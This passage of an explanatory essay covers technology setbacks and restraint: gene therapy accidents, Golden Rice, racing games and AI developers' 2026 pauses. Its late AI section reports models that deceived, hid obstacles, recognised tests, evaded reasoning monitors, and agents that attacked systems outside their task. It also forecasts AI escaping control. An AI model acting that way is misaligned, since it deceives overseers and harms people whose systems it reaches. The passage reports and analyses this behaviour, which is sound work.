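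Once researchers knew the cause, they removed the part of the virus that had switched on neighbouring genes. *Development of Safer Gene Delivery Systems* reviews this work. In 2014 doctors reported on nine boys treated with a redesigned virus. None had developed leukaemia after one to three years, though that was too short to rule out late cases. Skysona, a therapy for a fatal brain disease, also uses a redesigned virus, and by 2024 seven of its 67 trial patients had developed blood cancers. The redesign reduced one cause of cancer but did not make every such treatment safe.

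### Did the accidents cause the delay?

The FDA approved its first gene therapies in 2017, 18 years after Gelsinger's death and 27 years after the first American treatment trial. It approved Kymriah, for leukaemia, in August and Luxturna, for an inherited form of blindness, in December.

*Gene therapies development* counts 117 new trials worldwide in 1999 and no higher annual total until 2008, when researchers began 120. The number of new trials fell again from 2009 to 2012, with no new disaster to explain the drop, then reached 163 in 2015. Large investments also returned late. In 2013 the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia put $50 million into Spark Therapeutics, which developed Luxturna, and in 2018 Novartis paid $8.7 billion for another gene therapy company, AveXis.

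The accident may have done less damage than this suggests, because the methods of 1999 were poor. In Gelsinger's trial the virus reached only about 1 percent of liver cells, according to *Adenoviral Vectors for Gene Therapy of Hereditary Diseases*, although the same approach had restored most of the missing enzyme activity in mice. The treatment probably would have failed even if nobody had died. In 1995, four years before Gelsinger's death, an NIH panel found no gene therapy trial that clearly showed a benefit to patients.

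Europe offers a partial check on how much the FDA's halts delayed gene therapy, because they did not apply there. European regulators approved their first gene therapy in 2012, only five years before the Americans. But European doctors had their own leukaemia cases and also knew about Gelsinger's death, so the accidents may have slowed work there too.

The accident may have sped up one line of research. Wilson agreed to restrictions on his human research and turned to looking for better vectors, the viruses that carry genes into cells. His laboratory isolated AAV9, which AveXis used in Zolgensma, a treatment for babies with a deadly muscle-wasting disease. The accidents probably delayed gene therapy by some years, but poor vectors seem to explain more of the 18-year wait.

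### Elevidys: the liver again

The improved viruses used in gene therapy have brought back an old danger. Sarepta's Elevidys treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which destroys boys' muscles and usually causes death in early adulthood. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2023 because it produced a shortened muscle protein. A later trial of 125 boys missed its main goal, but in 2024 a senior FDA official overruled his reviewers and widened the approval to older patients, including those who could no longer walk.

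In March and June 2025 Sarepta announced that two teenage boys had died of liver failure after treatment. Neither could walk, and such patients are usually heavier, which means a larger dose because doctors set it by weight. A 50-kilogram boy receives about 175 times as many virus particles as Gelsinger did, though the viruses are different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. In 2018 Wilson's laboratory had reported severe liver damage in monkeys given very high doses of a related virus.

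After the second death, Sarepta stopped supplying Elevidys for patients who couldn't walk. In July a man died of liver failure in a trial of another Sarepta therapy that used the same virus. The FDA asked the company to stop all Elevidys shipments on 18 July. Sarepta refused at first, then agreed three days later. On 28 July the FDA let treatment resume for boys who could still walk. That November it limited approval to them, added its most serious warning and required a study of about 200 patients.

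Sarepta's business did not recover as quickly as its shipments. *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026) reports that Elevidys sales were declining and competitors were emerging when the company replaced its chief executive in July 2026. Doubt about the benefit makes the deaths harder to accept, because a treatment that clearly kept boys walking for ten more years could justify more risk than one with a marginal benefit.

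### How Europe's precautionary approvals worked

European Union law requires a permit for each engineered crop, whether it will be grown there or only imported. The European Food Safety Authority reviews the evidence, and national governments then vote. A decision needs the votes of at least 55 percent of the countries, representing at least 65 percent of the population. Governments hardly ever reach that majority for or against, so the decision returns to the European Commission, which usually allows imports but rarely cultivation.

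A maize called 1507, which makes its own insecticide, shows how long an EU decision on an engineered crop can take. In 2001 its developer applied to grow it in the EU, and the EU's food safety authority repeatedly found it safe. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. The next year 19 of 28 governments opposed the maize, which was too few to reject it, but the Commission never issued the permit.

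European farmers grow only one engineered crop commercially, a maize that was approved in 1998 and is grown mostly in Spain. Yet Europe imports about 30 million tonnes of soya a year for animal feed, most of it engineered. Growing a crop poses some risks that importing it doesn't, such as pollen reaching wild relatives, but maize has no wild relatives in most of Europe. Since 2015, European governments have been able to ban cultivation without showing that the crop is harmful.

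The rules became a problem for newer techniques that change a plant's own genes without adding foreign ones. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the old law covered these techniques too. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to treat many edited plants much like conventional ones, if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. Plants with genes from unrelated species would stay under the old rules.

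### Golden Rice and the cost of delay

Golden Rice is one of those plants, with added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and about half of them die within a year of losing their sight, according to Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*.

They estimated what ten years of delay had cost India. They took an earlier study's pessimistic forecast of the rice's benefits and assumed that farmers could have started planting it in 2002. They then compared this with a start in 2012, counting each later year for about 3 percent less than the one before:

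```
Healthy years of life saved, starting in 2002:   5.567 million
Healthy years of life saved, starting in 2012:   4.142 million
Loss from the delay:                             1.425 million
```

These "life-years" include years spent blind or ill as well as years lost to early death. Without discounting, the loss is 2.04 million life-years, or about 204,000 a year. That is only 9 percent of the yearly harm from vitamin A deficiency in India, so the estimate does not depend on the rice preventing most of that harm.

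Wesseler and Zilberman also asked how costly the government must have feared the rice would be for waiting to make sense. They used the idea of quasi-option value from Arrow and Fisher. Let μ be the discount rate, q the chance that the fears prove unfounded, and h the yearly rate at which the question gets settled. Waiting makes sense only if

```
feared cost  >  (benefits − ordinary costs) × (μ + (1 − q) × h) / (μ + h)

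With μ = 0.03, q = 0.5 and h = 0.1:
feared cost  >  $2.76 billion × 0.61  =  about $1.7 billion
```

That is about 85 times the cost of introducing the rice. They call it a measure of the opposition's economic power, but it only shows what a government weighing costs and benefits would have had to believe, and India's government may not have weighed them.

### Was the plant ready?

The weakest assumption is the starting date. In *Bringing a Superfood Down to Earth* (2015), the anthropologist Glenn Stone wrote that the best Golden Rice varieties in the Philippines still yielded less than the same rice without the new genes, and that breeders had not yet applied for approval. He expected breeding to take another three to five years. *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*, from Washington University in St. Louis, quotes Stone and a colleague calling the claim that the rice was nearly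 ready in 2002 "silly".

The first Golden Rice prototype contained less than a twentieth as much beta-carotene as the best later version. Experiments in India also support him. Bollinedi, Krishnan and colleagues bred a later version into Swarna, a popular Indian rice (*Molecular and Functional Characterization of GR2-R1 Event Based Backcross Derived Lines*, 2017). The plants grew to about half the normal height and yielded 8.3 grams of grain each, compared with 23.2 grams for sister plants without the new genes, so no farmer would have wanted to plant them. The inserted DNA had disrupted a gene that helps control growth.

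Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that regulation had slowed the breeding too. Regulators approve one particular insertion of the new genes, so developers usually choose one early and cross it into local varieties. Testing several at once would have been faster, but the rules made that very expensive. If each insertion had a one in three chance of producing a healthy plant, a team pursuing six would have a 91 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 33 percent for a team pursuing one.

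Both sides have a point, so the 1.4 million figure is not a reliable measure of the harm done by opposition to Golden Rice. If Indian farmers couldn't have had a good plant before 2012 under any rules, the ban did no harm in those years, and any harm would have come later. At the same yearly rate, a usable plant available from 2019 would have saved about 1.6 million healthy years by the end of 2026, though this estimate doesn't account for the time farmers take to adopt a new variety or any fall in vitamin A deficiency.

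Other programmes can also greatly reduce vitamin A deficiency. Stone reports that the share of Filipino children with the deficiency fell from 40.1 percent in 2003 to 15.2 percent in 2008 without Golden Rice. Wesseler and Zilberman answer that the problem persists in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where the rice could help reduce it cheaply.

### Approved, planted and stopped

By 2018 regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had judged Golden Rice safe to eat. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial planting, according to PhilRice, the government institute that helped develop it. According to the Australian National University, planting began across seven provinces, and the team added the rice to school and emergency meals.

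Farmers' groups and Greenpeace went to court in October 2022, and on 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and an insect-resistant eggplant. The Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* reports that the judges relied on the constitutional right to a healthy environment and the lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects. San Francisco's precautionary law uses the same phrase, but the Philippine court made it a standard that the crops had to meet, which no food could do.

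PhilRice appealed, and the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Philippine regulators could still approve other engineered crops after the ruling. In April 2026 they approved HIZ039, another engineered rice, which contains extra iron and zinc, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026).

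### Can evidence end a setback?

| Setback | What officials did | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Gelsinger's death** | Suspended one institute's trials | Trial numbers recovered by 2008 |
| **Leukaemia cases** | Halted one type of American trial for about three months | Safer viruses in use, some cancer risk remains |
| **Elevidys deaths** | Had all shipments stopped for about a week | On sale for fewer patients, with a new study required |
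| **EU crop rules** | Rarely allowed cultivation | Looser rules agreed for many edited plants only |
| **Golden Rice** | Revoked the Philippine permit | No known ruling on the appeal |

An accident can leave evidence that researchers can use. Doctors could examine the children's leukaemia cells, find where the virus had inserted its DNA and design a safer one. Under a ban, researchers may be unable to gather such evidence. Nobody has shown that Golden Rice improves the health of poorly fed children eating ordinary meals, and finding out requires families to grow and eat it. In 2013 a Philippine court permanently barred even field trials of the insect-resistant eggplant. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2015, then set it aside in 2016 because the trials had already finished.

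Chernobyl is the strongest counter-example, since engineers identified the cause but many countries still built far fewer reactors afterwards. European crop policy also counts against the theory. Americans have grown and eaten engineered crops since 1996, so European governments had plenty of evidence from abroad, yet they mostly kept voting against the crops. The Philippine judges also had evidence from elsewhere. In a randomised trial in Bangladesh, farmers who planted a similar eggplant harvested roughly 50% more and used less pesticide.

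Evidence seems to end a setback only when somebody has to act on it. The FDA had to decide whether each halted trial could restart, and families of sick children wanted the trials to resume. European governments could oppose a crop for years without saying what evidence would change their minds, and their voters gained little from cheaper maize. The children who might benefit from Golden Rice are poor and have little political influence. These differences may explain how long the setbacks lasted better than whether they began with an accident or a ban.

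HIZ039, a rice enriched with iron and zinc, may soon test this. The farmers' network MASIPAG, which helped bring the Golden Rice case, wants planting suspended and says that poverty, not a lack of engineered rice, causes malnutrition, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026). PhilRice still has to register the variety and study its effect on nutrition, so opponents could win another ban before anyone knows whether the rice improves nutrition.

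## Can one developer hold back while rivals press on?

No other country gained an advantage over the Philippines by growing Golden Rice while a court there forbade it. But a company that spends six months testing an AI model risks losing customers and investors to one that doesn't. Some critics of restraint conclude that a developer achieves nothing by holding back alone, because a less careful rival will release much the same product anyway. Whether they are right depends on how much each side gains by hurrying and whether each can find out what the other is doing.

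### The dilemma in numbers

Suppose two firms are developing the same product for a market worth 100. If both test it properly, or both skip the tests, they finish together and get 50 each. If only one skips the tests, it finishes first and takes 80. But each firm that skips the tests creates a risk of an accident that would turn customers against the whole industry, and that risk costs each of the two firms 20 on average.

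| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| **A skips the tests** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If B tests, A does better by skipping the tests (60 against 50). If B skips them, A still does better by skipping (10 against 0). B faces the same choice, so both skip and get 10 each, when they would have got 50 each if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It arises because a firm that skips the tests gains 30 in sales and bears only 20 of the accident cost, while its rival loses 50. Any harm to the public would be in addition to these losses.

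A fine of more than 10 for skipping tests would make testing the best choice whatever the rival does. Both firms should want such a rule, but it has to apply to both. If B is in a country that doesn't enforce it, B still skips the tests, and A gets 0 if it obeys. Liability can have the same effect as a fine. If a firm that skipped the tests also had to pay for its rival's accident losses, it would gain 30 in sales but bear 40 in costs.

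Verification lets each firm promise to test for as long as the other does, without changing the payoffs. Suppose the contest repeats every year for ten years, and a firm that discovers cheating stops testing too. A firm that cheats gains 10 for each year it goes undetected and loses 40 for each year after that, so it comes out ahead only if the cheating stays hidden for more than eight of the ten years. The threat is weaker near the end, when little time remains for punishment. It would also be weak in a race that one AI system could win permanently.

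### When cooperation holds

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, give a general condition. If p is the chance that the rival will be careful, a firm should be careful when

```
p × (payoff if both are careful) + (1 − p) × (payoff from being careful alone)
     >  p × (payoff from being careless alone) + (1 − p) × (payoff if both are careless)
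```

Firms are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more, gain more if everyone is careful, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by being careless alone, or suffer more if everyone is careless.

Trust doesn't help in the example above, because a firm does better by skipping tests even when it is certain its rival will test. But suppose some engineers resign from a firm that skips while its rival tests, which cuts its payoff from 60 to 45, and nobody resigns when both firms skip. A firm then does better by testing if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to test. With this modest penalty in place, talks and published safety records could lead firms to test by making them more confident that their rivals will too.

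Drug companies also profit from being first, but Askell and colleagues argue that they don't race to cut safety because regulation, lawsuits and customers already make them pay for much of the harm they cause. They also compare two industries that tried to police themselves. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American reactors, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme. One likely reason is that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can punish a nuclear operator that ignores the institute. Rivals that agree to slow down can also face antitrust problems, as AI firms have found.

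All this assumes that being first brings a large advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, and cite research showing that firms entering a market later often do better. Boeing, for example, learned from the Comet's failures without suffering them itself.

### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its project succeeds rather than ending in disaster. All teams have the same level of enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

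Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability, including their own** | 0% | 60% |
| **Only their own capability** | 33% | 67% |
| **Everyone's capability** | 42% | 67% |

More rivals raise the danger because each team has a smaller chance of winning, so it gives up less by taking risks. Knowledge of rivals' capabilities also raises it, because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, which is full safety. A leader ahead by 0.3 therefore runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

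Neither result always holds. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra rivals make the race safer. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. When enmity between teams is low and risk-taking matters a lot, the race can be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own.

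Reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk in every version. Halving it in the five-team race cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent when the teams have no information, and from 67 to 45 percent when they have full information. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through joint projects and shared aims.

The finding about knowledge concerns how capable a rival is, whereas an inspector would check how careful it is, so the finding doesn't directly count against verification. An inspector inside a laboratory would probably learn both, however, so inspectors would need rules about what they may pass on. The model also leaves out fines, lawsuits and agreements, so it describes the race before anyone has tried to fix it.

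### Why aviation didn't hurry to use AI

Will Hunt interviewed people across the aviation industry to learn whether competition was rushing AI into aircraft. In *Research summary*, an account of Hunt's report, Gupta (2020) says the industry was using automation mainly for lower-risk jobs such as planning routes and predicting when parts need maintenance. Airlines were this cautious despite thin profit margins, volatile fuel bills and plenty of data, which might be expected to speed adoption. Military aviation was more cautious still.

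Hunt found two main reasons companies held back. First, certification delays any return for years, and regulators had no settled way to test such systems, so companies waited for standards. Second, a crash scares passengers away from every airline. When Airbus ran an advertisement implying that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it.

The first reason works like the fine in the two-firm example, because a company gains nothing by finishing early if it can't sell an uncertified system. The protection fails when the regulator misses a serious safety problem, as it did when Boeing hurried the 737 MAX to market to compete with Airbus. Hunt's evidence is also from 2020, when AI was much less capable, so some of the patience he found may have come from companies having little worth rushing to market.

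### What states have given up

Some governments have held back from powerful technologies despite having rivals and no regulator above them to rely on. Maas reports that about 31 to 38 countries pursued or considered nuclear weapons and that most stopped. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. After the Vietnam War, treaties ended American attempts to use the weather as a weapon.

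Many of these governments gave up little. A country with ordinary hydrogen bombs has hardly any use for Teller's, and radioactive dust is a poor substitute for either kind of bomb. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are better evidence because such weapons plainly have military value, though some of those countries could rely on an ally's arsenal. Maas himself doubts that the pattern carries over easily to AI. He thinks states found restraint easier when a project was long and uncertain with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He considers these features weaker or absent in AI.

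Public pressure may also make a government hold back. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, asked "Have We Ever Said No?" and looked at protests against six kinds of technology. He estimated how much they had raised the chance of each outcome. Some of his figures are:

| Outcome | Increase in its probability |
|---|---|
| **Harvard's test of a way to dim sunlight is cancelled** | 30 to 60 points |
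| **Europe stops approving engineered crops in the late 1990s** | 30 to 50 points |
| **Germany closes its nuclear power plants** | 10 to 30 points |
| **Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons** | 5 to 15 points |
| **Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme** | 1 to 15 points |

These are rough guesses. Harrison spent only two to five hours researching each case, and he discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. He concludes that geopolitical incentives don't override everything else. But his highest estimate, 40 to 70 points, is for Britain's stricter climate policy in 2019, which didn't weaken its defences. In the nuclear weapons cases, he credits protest with 20 to 40 points for Ronald Reagan's move toward a freeze, but no more than 15 for the treaties that followed or for the decisions in Kazakhstan and Sweden. Sweden also had other reasons to stop, since its leaders thought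 a small arsenal would be expensive, deter little and perhaps draw the country into a war. Successful protests can also do harm, as in Germany, where nuclear closures led to more deaths from air pollution.

Harrison's most useful case may be the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. By one estimate he cites, the United States would have gained about $3.5 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, by carrying out the 1987 Montreal Protocol on its own, at a cost of $21 billion. The United States therefore had no reason to cheat, whatever other countries did, and the chemical company DuPont expected to profit from substitutes. Some agreements that look like successful cooperation may have held because the main parties were never in a prisoner's dilemma.

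### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows what can happen when nobody checks compliance. In November 1969 the United States announced that it would end its own programme without asking for anything in return, and it then destroyed its stockpiles. Britain proposed a treaty that included inspections and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

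A few months earlier, the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its programme. It set up a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, in 1973. *Biological Weapons*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, puts the peak workforce at 25,000 to 32,000. Leitenberg says some of the factories could together have made thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to.

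Western governments got firm evidence only in October 1989, when the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as 15 times, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect. Russia agreed that year to open its military sites, but the negotiations collapsed in 1996, and three laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

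It isn't certain that inspections would have prevented this, partly because historians don't know why the Soviet leaders did it. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that even a 900-page study, which Leitenberg co-wrote, couldn't settle the programme's purpose. If the Soviet leaders feared a secret American programme, inspections in America might have reassured them. American agencies had used a double agent to tell Moscow that such a programme existed, though Leitenberg concludes from interviews that this didn't affect the Soviet decision. If the leaders simply wanted the weapons, inspectors could at least have raised the alarm sooner. Access did help later, when Western aid programmes got people into the former civilian sites and confirmed that the sites had switched to legitimate work.

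The Soviet betrayal did less military damage to the United States than one might expect. Soviet delivery systems couldn't reach any American state except Alaska, and the United States still had its nuclear weapons. Europe and China were more exposed, as were Soviet citizens, at least 66 of whom died when anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979. A country can sometimes safely stop alone if it has another way to defend itself, but it shouldn't assume that a rival has stopped just because the rival signed a treaty.

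### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

President Trump said in September 2026 that whoever wins with AI wins, two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the AI industry to slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost America its edge over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed for the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, considers significant safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident.

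The case for pressing on is strongest if a short lead could bring lasting power. A government with much better AI might break into its rivals' military networks or use its AI to build even better AI, so its rivals could never catch up. In that case, holding back alone would be disastrous. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that giving up safety rules to win the race makes sense only if the lead lasts, rules slow developers substantially, and racing makes a country safer, and he rejects all three assumptions.

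On the first point, he cites a ranking based on users' preferences, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. It shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China. This is good evidence that leads were hard to keep, but it doesn't show that slowing down is harmless. If a rival is only three months behind, a six-month pause lets the rival take the lead. Whether that matters depends on what a country can do with a three-month lead.

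On the second, Abiri points out that China regulates AI too, so American developers aren't racing a rival without rules. A security assessment there held up Baidu's chatbot for about six months. He also argues that good rules speed up innovation. Companies in a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision got approval 40 percent faster than usual. But such schemes may attract firms that were already well prepared, and the nuclear record shows that rules can slow an industry a lot. The argument about speed also supports regulation more than pacing, since pacing is meant to slow development.

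Abiri's third and most important objection is that hurried, unregulated development gives a country's enemies better tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because AI models leak and spread. He argues that it could also end with systems nobody controls. In the two-firm example, a firm that skips tests gains 30 and loses only 20 in accidents. If it lost more than 30, testing would be the better choice whatever its rival did, and no treaty would be necessary. Abiri in effect believes that governments are in that position and haven't noticed. He makes a good case that the danger is larger than politicians admit, but neither he nor those who want to press on can put a number on it.

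His evidence on diplomacy is discouraging. At a 2023 summit in Britain, the United States, China and other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. He reads the declaration as binding them only to meet again.

### Does a paused technology leap ahead afterwards?

Even a pause that every country joined might fail if progress caught up as soon as it ended. Chips could keep improving during an AI pause, so developers might afterwards train far more powerful systems all at once. People who worry about this call the stored-up progress an overhang. If chips improved by 30 percent a year, the same money would buy about 3.7 times as much computing power after five years. A sudden jump in AI capabilities would leave safety researchers less time to study each new generation of AI than they would have had without a pause.

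*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, from the research group AI Impacts, describes a search through several hundred graphs of technical progress for a case where progress stopped for an outside reason, then rose rapidly toward its old trend. None was a good match. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled when the Second World War began. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and when drivers put them in cars in 1963, the record rose rapidly for two years. It didn't quite return to its earlier trend, and it soon stalled again.

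One suggested reason is that governments rarely lift a ban completely. Investors and skilled workers also leave a field that has been stopped, and may be slow to return. A pause in AI development can also slow progress in advanced chips, because AI developers buy a large share of them. If this cut the yearly improvement in computing power per dollar from 30 to 15 percent, it would take five years to double.

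The search is reassuring but inconclusive, because few important technologies have stopped for an outside reason and then restarted freely. AI Impacts still considers an overhang plausible, though not the most likely result.

The reasons for doubting an overhang are also weaker when only one developer pauses. Its rivals keep buying chips, training engineers and publishing some of their methods, and it can use all of these when it starts again. That makes a later leap more likely, but the leap may only bring the developer level with systems its rivals have already released. A company loses less by holding back alone when it can catch up more easily.

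## Do these records carry over to AI?

Catching up seems fairly easy in AI. According to Amodei, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In 2026, two of them held back models they had built or were about to train.

### What developers held back in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic kept its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale because it was so much better than earlier models at breaking into computer systems. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave it to selected organisations, which used it to look for flaws in their own software. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

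Commey objected to withholding a model because ordinary defenders wait longer than well-resourced attackers. Project Glasswing instead served defenders first, which helps for as long as attackers can't get something similar elsewhere.

The head start lasted about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Repairs took much longer. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had only reported to the software's maintainers. Five months after the general release, about 4 percent of these flaws were marked as fixed.

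The inequality in the first section assumed that a flaw does no harm once somebody finds it. Here it needs another term, f, for the share of discovered flaws that somebody repairs before attackers can use them:

```
Delay pays when  p × d × f × L  >  c
```

If every flaw were equally dangerous and f were 0.04, the delay would prevent only 4% of the harm one would estimate from the number of flaws discovered. The real share is probably higher, since maintainers tend to fix the worst flaws first and may not report every repair. But the benefit of a longer restriction would still have been limited by how fast maintainers could fix flaws, so paying for more maintainers might have achieved more than waiting another month.

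OpenAI's case was closer to an ordinary testing gate. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, having planned to release it in October 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

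The delay had little downside, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that this model scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention something that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety report on the new model, which found more signs of the model detecting when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

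OpenAI's tests stopped one bad model, whereas the FAA failed to stop the first version of the 737 MAX. It is harder to tell how much safer OpenAI's replacement model is, because a model that recognises a test may behave better only during the test.

### Why Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 and wants pacing now

Campaigners asked for a pause in AI development as early as 2023. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that this made little sense then because nobody had a good use for the time. The models of 2023 could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone in a sustained way, so Amodei thinks studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine. In terms of the inequality, he believes d was close to zero in 2023 and has since risen.

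This argument is good for laboratory research but weaker for the other purposes a pause might have served. Legislators could have used 2023 to decide who may audit an AI company, and companies could have used it to protect their models from theft. Neither task required a model capable of deception, and both are still unfinished.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first, he writes, is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it does more of the work of building the next models, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, though they did little damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group, just as badly aligned, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.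 This is one executive's forecast, and he gives no probability for it.

His September essay proposes three steps:

1. Each leading developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of competition law.
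3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into five principles for legislation. He still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on the essay, summarises the principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, meaning those with the most capable models:

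- A developer would have to assess the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
- The law would require the embedded evaluators of the September plan.
- A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successor.
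- Above certain levels of capability, a developer could not train or release a model without matching improvements in safety and security.

### What Anthropic did, and how much time it buys

Anthropic also took some steps alone. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's alignment and guard its weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them has the model. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Parekh writes that the company plans to continue this second pause until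 it has improved its classifiers, which detect attempts at misuse.

The delay in training is a significant setback by industry standards. A forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between a tenth and a quarter of that lead, and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival.

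The wait before using a new model to build the next one is a much smaller sacrifice. Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, but Anthropic is trying only 14. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models remain before AI escapes human control. His sum, extended to the longer waits, gives:

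```
6 generations × 14 days  =   84 days
6 generations × 60 days  =  360 days
6 generations × 90 days  =  540 days
```

In his September essay, Amodei said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. On Häggström's assumption, the legal version would add about a year, while the version Anthropic has adopted would take 26 generations to add that much. Even these estimates overstate the time gained, because a company can keep improving its models with the help of older ones during each wait. But the waits would still be useful, since Anthropic lets its safety and security teams use the new model from the start.

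Both of Anthropic's pauses end when the company decides it has made enough progress. If it isn't satisfied by January, it can extend the delay. The biologists of 1974 also judged their own progress, but at a meeting that journalists attended.

### The White House accord

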